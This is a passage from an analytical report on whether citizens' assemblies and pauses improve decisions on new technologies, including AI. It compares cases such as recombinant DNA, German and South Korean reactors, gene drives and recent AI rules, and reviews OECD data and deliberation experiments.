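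That control is awkward in any public consultation and much worse in one about AI, because the companies would be running a discussion of their own regulation. A facilitator can influence people without lying, by explaining one side's case a little more clearly or choosing which comment to summarize first. The biases of several hundred human facilitators partly cancel out, but a single model used in every group would bias them all in the same direction. Organizers could detect some of this bias by giving half the groups a different company's model and comparing the votes, much as the South Korean committee reversed the order of the two camps' chapters in half its briefing books.

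Weinberg thinks that public bodies are poorly equipped to make such checks. Most lack the staff to evaluate the tools they buy, often give up their right to audit them, and have no international standard to follow. Software also can't remove the longest delays. South Korea's committee finished in 88 days without AI facilitators. In France, ministers and parliament had the convention's proposals for longer than its members did, and faster summaries would not have shortened that stage.

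### A citizens' track at the UN

Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. About 30 organizations support it, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The campaign launched a white paper around the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, and published recommendations for the next session at the end of that month. In September it held workshops online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for communities to run their own assemblies.

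The campaign's interim secretariat, the British group Connected by Data, had been comparing designs since at least 2024. Its *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists several that don't require a single world assembly. Partners could hold local dialogues within a common framework and combine the results in a global report. Or an expert group with its own budget could commission work from existing assemblies, for example asking a standing climate assembly to consider AI's effects on the environment. Using existing assemblies would save the months organizers normally spend recruiting members.

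DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, has doubts about a global one on AI and argues for local and regional engagement instead. A city or state can act on what its residents conclude, as Cambridge did, though only within its own powers. A citizens' track could gather views from people everywhere, but the Dialogue it reported to could not act on their conclusions. The campaigners have until the next session, in May 2027, to secure that track.

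## What the cases share, and whether extra time improved the decisions

Nobody has yet convened an assembly on the pace of AI, so the best guide to what one could achieve is how earlier bodies performed. The table compares the nine cases. Brussels and Sacramento form one case but have separate rows. For public deliberation on AI, the table uses Taiwan's panel on scam ads as the example because the company exercises produced no binding rules.

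| Case | Kind of body | Type of question | Months to conclusion | Months to binding force | Route to binding force | Did the decision last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, NIH, 1975–76 | Expert commission | Rule-writing | 9 | 16 | Funding condition | Yes, in looser form |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | Appointed residents | Go/no-go | 4.5 | 6 | Ordinance | Yes, apart from an accidental repeal |
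| German reactors, 2011 | Expert commission | Value question | 2 | 3 | Law | Yes |
| South Korean reactors, 2017 | Panel chosen by lottery | Go/no-go | 3 | Never | Promised adoption | Yes on the two reactors, no on wider policy |
| French climate policy, 2019–21 | Citizens' assembly | Rule-writing | 9 | 23 | Law and decrees | At most a fifth of it unchanged |
| Gene drives at the UN, from 2016 | Multi-stakeholder forum, with governments deciding | Go/no-go, then rule-writing | About 24, to the 2018 conditions | Never | None | Yes, but untested |
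| American virus research, 2014–17 | Expert commission | Rule-writing | 19 | 38, in part | Funding condition | For about seven years |
| EU code for AI models, 2024–25 | Expert drafters in a multi-stakeholder forum | Rule-writing | 9 | 10, in part | Power delegated in advance | So far |
| California's AI law, 2024–25 | Expert commission | Rule-writing | 9 | 12 | Law | So far |
| Taiwanese scam ads, 2024 | Panel chosen by lottery | Rule-writing | Under 2 | 4 | Law | So far |

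The first row starts from the first meeting of NIH's advisory committee, the day after the Asilomar conference. The rules took 26 months if measured from April 1974, when Paul Berg's committee met.

Deliberation was rarely the slow part. In eight of the table's ten rows, the body finished in about nine months or less, but only five decisions had any binding force within a year. In those five, someone with the power to act was ready to do so: a city council in Cambridge, a government with a majority in Germany, and lawmakers in Brussels, Sacramento and Taipei.

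The kind of body made less difference, since expert commissions were behind both the three-month German decision and the 38-month American one. A decision's survival is also weak evidence of its quality. Germany's decision lasted partly because closed reactors are hard to restart, and NIH's lasted because NIH kept changing it.

### How typical the cases are

Famous cases are a poor sample because people write about a process when it does something remarkable. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, has a broader collection of 289 processes from 1986 to 2019 in which public authorities consulted people chosen by lottery. In their 2020 analysis of the collection for the OECD, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that most took six or seven months, including recruitment and preparation.

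How long a body deliberates depends heavily on its format. The most common format, the citizens' jury, has about 34 members, who meet for four days over five weeks. Citizens' assemblies are larger and meet for an average of almost 19 days over 47 weeks, according to Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes*. That average comes from only six assemblies, one of which, in Ireland, covered five subjects.

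About half of the processes with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. With 12 weeks of preparation, an average assembly would take 59 weeks and an average jury 17. If preparation counts toward the twelve-month limit, the average assembly fails that test even before politicians read its report. Standing bodies can skip some of this preparation but are still uncommon. OECD's *Innovative citizen participation* counts 41 permanent arrangements in 2023, up from 22 in 2020.

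Panels have considered new technologies before. In a consensus conference, a format from Denmark, about 16 people meet for four days over two weeks, often to discuss a technology. Česnulaitytė notes in *Key trends* that authorities often put technology questions to panels chosen by lottery between 1995 and 2005 and have done so less since.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė had figures on how authorities responded to the recommendations for only 55 processes. Authorities carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 percent of these processes, all of them in 36 percent, and none in 11 percent. The OECD had no such figures for the other 227 processes in its member countries. The share in which authorities carried out more than half would be 15 percent if they had ignored the advice in all of those, and 95 percent if they had mostly followed it. The real figure is probably below 76 percent,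 because officials who follow advice have more reason to tell people about it.

Most of these processes were also local or regional (70 percent of 148 held between 2021 and 2023, according to the OECD's *Citizen participation and deliberation*). World Resources Institute's *Citizens' Assemblies and the Climate Emergency* reports that climate assemblies have had more influence locally than nationally. What a city did with advice on road safety or its budget is therefore weak evidence about what a national government would do with advice on frontier models.

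Adoption is also different from influence, because a government may adopt something it was going to do anyway. In *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making?*, Pfeffer (2026) tried to separate the two by taking about 490 recommendations from six climate assemblies in western Europe and asking, for each one, what would have happened without the assembly. The evidence came from more than 400 documents and 76 expert interviews and surveys, some with the officials who wrote the policies.

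In France, about one recommendation in three made a difference, often in weakened form. In Austria, Germany, Scotland, the United Kingdom and Berlin, few or none did. Governments had ignored or rejected about six in ten of the recommendations that had no effect, and the rest added little to what governments were already doing. Averchenkova and colleagues counted 71 percent of the French proposals as implemented at least in part, roughly double the share that Pfeffer could trace to the convention. The two studies used different methods, so the gap only roughly shows how much adoption counts overstate influence.

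Pfeffer attributes the French exception to political leadership and an unusually strong mandate. President Macron's "without filter" promise drew press attention and gave campaigners a commitment to hold him to. A promise to adopt a body's recommendations can still be worth having even though it fails the first test.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also reprint a checklist with the OECD data, under which a question is unsuitable for public deliberation if it is purely technical, needs an immediate response, or needs only a yes or no. This advice fits these cases badly. Cambridge and South Korea both asked a yes-or-no question, and politicians acted on both answers within weeks. The checklist makes sense for organizers who want a rich set of recommendations, but for a body that advises a government, a yes-or-no answer has the advantage of being hard to reinterpret.

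### Three things time can buy

People who ask for more time may want it for **new evidence** (facts that nobody had before), **learning** (decision-makers absorbing facts that somebody already had), or **bargaining** (the people with power agreeing on what to do). Five of the cases included a halt to the disputed activity, and those halts produced very different amounts of each.

| Halt | New evidence | Learning | Bargaining | What came only afterwards |
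|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 7 months | Little | Fast and uneven | Among scientists only | Most of the evidence on the danger; outside criticism of the draft rules |
| Cambridge, 7 months | Little | About 100 hours of testimony and discussion | Brief, in the council | Experiments suggesting that the danger was small |
| German reactors, 3 months | A review of all 17 plants | Limited on alternatives to nuclear power | Intense, within the coalition | European safety tests; estimates of deaths from coal |
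| South Korean reactors, 3 months | Little | A month of study and a weekend of discussion | Little | The regulator's requests for more accident data |
| American virus research, 38 months | A commissioned study of risks and benefits | Extensive | Slow | Wider definitions and heavier penalties |

Some learning took place during every halt, but substantial new evidence emerged in only two, both times from a study that officials had commissioned. Neither study needed the halt, because engineers can examine a reactor while it runs and the virus study did not depend on any of the suspended experiments.

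Much of the evidence that later changed people's minds came from experience gained by going ahead. Scientists learned how weak the feared bacteria were by working with them, and economists could measure the harm from coal only after it had replaced nuclear power. A halt that also stops the research needed to judge the danger will delay that knowledge.

Bargaining is the hardest of the three to schedule. Germany's coalition settled its differences in weeks because it had set itself a deadline. American officials took far longer to turn the virus board's advice into a policy, though they had no new study to wait for. At the UN, governments have been negotiating over gene drives for ten years with no moratorium in place.

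### What experiments show about learning

In the cases above, nobody knows what the members would have thought if they had not taken part. Some studies can answer that question for their own participants, because they compare them with similar people who did not take part.

In one of the largest American studies, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed 523 registered voters who spent a long weekend in Dallas in September 2019 discussing five subjects, including immigration, health care and the economy. A comparison group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats began far apart on 26 proposals, with many at opposite extremes. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average views were significantly closer on 20 of them. Republicans' views on the toughest immigration proposals shifted by as much as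 40 percentage points. The comparison group's views hardly changed.

By the following July, most of this had faded, and the participants' policy views no longer differed clearly from the comparison group's. Their interest in politics lasted longer. PolicyEd reports that a year later, participants who had previously paid little attention to politics were more likely than similar people in the comparison group to vote and to know which party controlled each house of Congress.

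Fishkin and colleagues argue that it does not matter if participants' new views fade after a consultation, because it is meant to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable if the government acts at once, as South Korea's did. Fading is a bigger problem when a bill takes most of a year to appear, because by then the members may no longer hold the views behind their recommendations. France's members were still angry about their lost proposals eight months later, so people who spend months drafting proposals may stay committed to them longer than people who spend a weekend answering a questionnaire stay committed to their answers.

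Other research has found similar short-term effects. *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes* used the random selection of members for Lisbon's citizens' assembly as a natural experiment. Two full days of meetings increased members' political knowledge and their sense that government responds to people like them, but not their trust in institutions or their grasp of how hard it is to make policy. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, a systematic review, concludes that participants usually change in the short run, but that it is unclear how long the changes last.

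Critics worry that discussion distorts opinions instead of improving them. *On a danger of deliberative democracy* warns of group polarization, in which people who discuss a question end up with more extreme views than they began with. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues looked for polarization, for members' views becoming more alike, and for groups moving toward the views of their socially advantaged members. They examined 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue from 21 deliberative polls, and found that none of the three effects was strong or routine. But deliberative polls have trained moderators, mixed groups and balanced briefings, so the result is less reassuring about a committee of like-minded specialists meeting in private.

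Biased briefing material is harder to rule out. The American comparison group received no briefing book and heard no experts, so the study measured only the effect of the whole weekend, not the separate effects of reading and discussion. An advisory committee whose members held differing views had checked the book for balance, but balance is a matter of judgment. The wording of the task can also steer the answer. Of the recommendations Pfeffer examined, 67 percent were more ambitious than government policy and only one was less ambitious. Pfeffer points out that people asked for solutions to climate change are unlikely to propose doing less. An assembly asked how to slow AI down would be just as unlikely to recommend speeding it up.

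Even a well-informed panel may not be especially persuasive to the public. Pfeffer also reports survey experiments in the United States and Germany in which an assembly's endorsement raised support for a costly carbon tax. Endorsement by a government or an environmental group raised support about as much, and endorsement by scientists raised it more.

### Did the halts improve the decisions?

A simple comparison gives no sign that the halts improved the decisions. Five cases had a halt (recombinant DNA, Cambridge, both sets of reactors and virus research), and five did not (France, gene drives, Brussels, Sacramento and Taiwan). Two decisions in the first group became binding within a year, compared with three in the second if the EU code counts. In each group, about three decisions were clearly well informed and two were only partly so.

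This does not show that halts are useless, because ten decisions are too few to show much. Even if the five that became binding within a year had split four to one in favor of halts, chance could explain it. If halts made no difference, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would still occur about one time in five.

The cases with a halt also differ from the others in ways besides the halt itself. A government can halt only a defined activity, so the question it faces is usually narrow and quicker to answer. France, for example, could not have halted its greenhouse gas emissions while 150 people discussed them. Governments also tend to halt activities when people are frightened, and that fear makes laws easier to pass. If the halted cases had done better, it would be impossible to tell whether the cause was the halt, the narrower question or the public's fear.

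Extra time very probably improved the decisions in Cambridge and at NIH. Cambridge's board needed its extension to hear all the testimony, and NIH's committee could weigh competing drafts, which the participants at Asilomar had no time to do. Germany's ethics commission had eight weeks and hardly examined how many people coal would kill. A few more months might have exposed that gap.

The virus pause is evidence against the idea that extra time improves decisions, because it continued long after the board had its study and added nothing comparable. Extra time can also make advice arrive too late to be useful. Pfeffer and Newig's *Citizens’ Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions* lists late timing among the reasons why Germany's climate assembly, which hoped to influence coalition talks after an election, had so little effect.

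In the successful cases, the learning did not depend on the halt. Members needed time and a defined task, and a halt does not provide either by itself. NIH's committee wrote its rules after the moratorium had ended, while scientists worked under interim ones. Cambridge's board could have heard the same witnesses with the laboratories open, and South Korea's panel could have met while construction continued.

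A halt limits what can go wrong in the meantime. This is a strong reason to halt when a single accident could be catastrophic, as critics of the virus experiments feared. It was a weak reason in South Korea, where the unfinished reactors contained no fuel and the halt mainly prevented further spending. A halt can also make a promise to listen more believable, since a government that keeps building while it consults looks as if it has already decided. The South Korean halt may have had that effect, although some people took it as a sign that the government had already decided against the reactors.

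### Too early to know, too late to change

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty behind all these cases in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can easily change its course, but they do not know what its effects will be. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads.

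In this dilemma, recombinant DNA was a case of deciding early in a technology's development. The scientists could stop their experiments with a letter, but they were guessing about the danger. The decisions on nuclear power came late, when its hazards were fairly well understood, but Germany had to compensate the power companies, and South Korea's builders had already spent heavily on the two reactors.

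A pause is meant to prolong the early stage. It works if knowledge grows during the pause and dependence on the technology does not. But a halt that covers safety research also holds back knowledge. And a halt on training new AI models would not stop businesses from building on existing ones, so dependence would continue to grow.

Collingridge advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily correct and to watch for signs that they had been wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. NIH's rules are a good example of this approach. The advice is harder to follow when a first mistake may be permanent, as with a gene drive that spreads beyond its trial site. In such cases, developers can try to make the technology itself easier to reverse.

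Delay usually costs much more than the deliberation itself. Česnulaitytė puts the average citizens' jury at about €67,000 and the average assembly at €1.8 million, while South Korea's three-month halt cost about $88 million. If wrongly scrapping the reactors would have wasted the estimated $2.3 billion, the exercise would have paid for itself if it made that mistake four percentage points less likely.

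The number of lives lost to delay cannot be estimated for the virus experiments, because experts disagree about whether the experiments help produce vaccines at all. For gene drives, the estimate depends on a technology that does not yet work outdoors. If a gene drive did work outdoors and could prevent a tenth of the world's malaria deaths, each month of delay would lead to about 5,000 more deaths. Many of the governments that can block wording at the UN have no malaria in their own countries.
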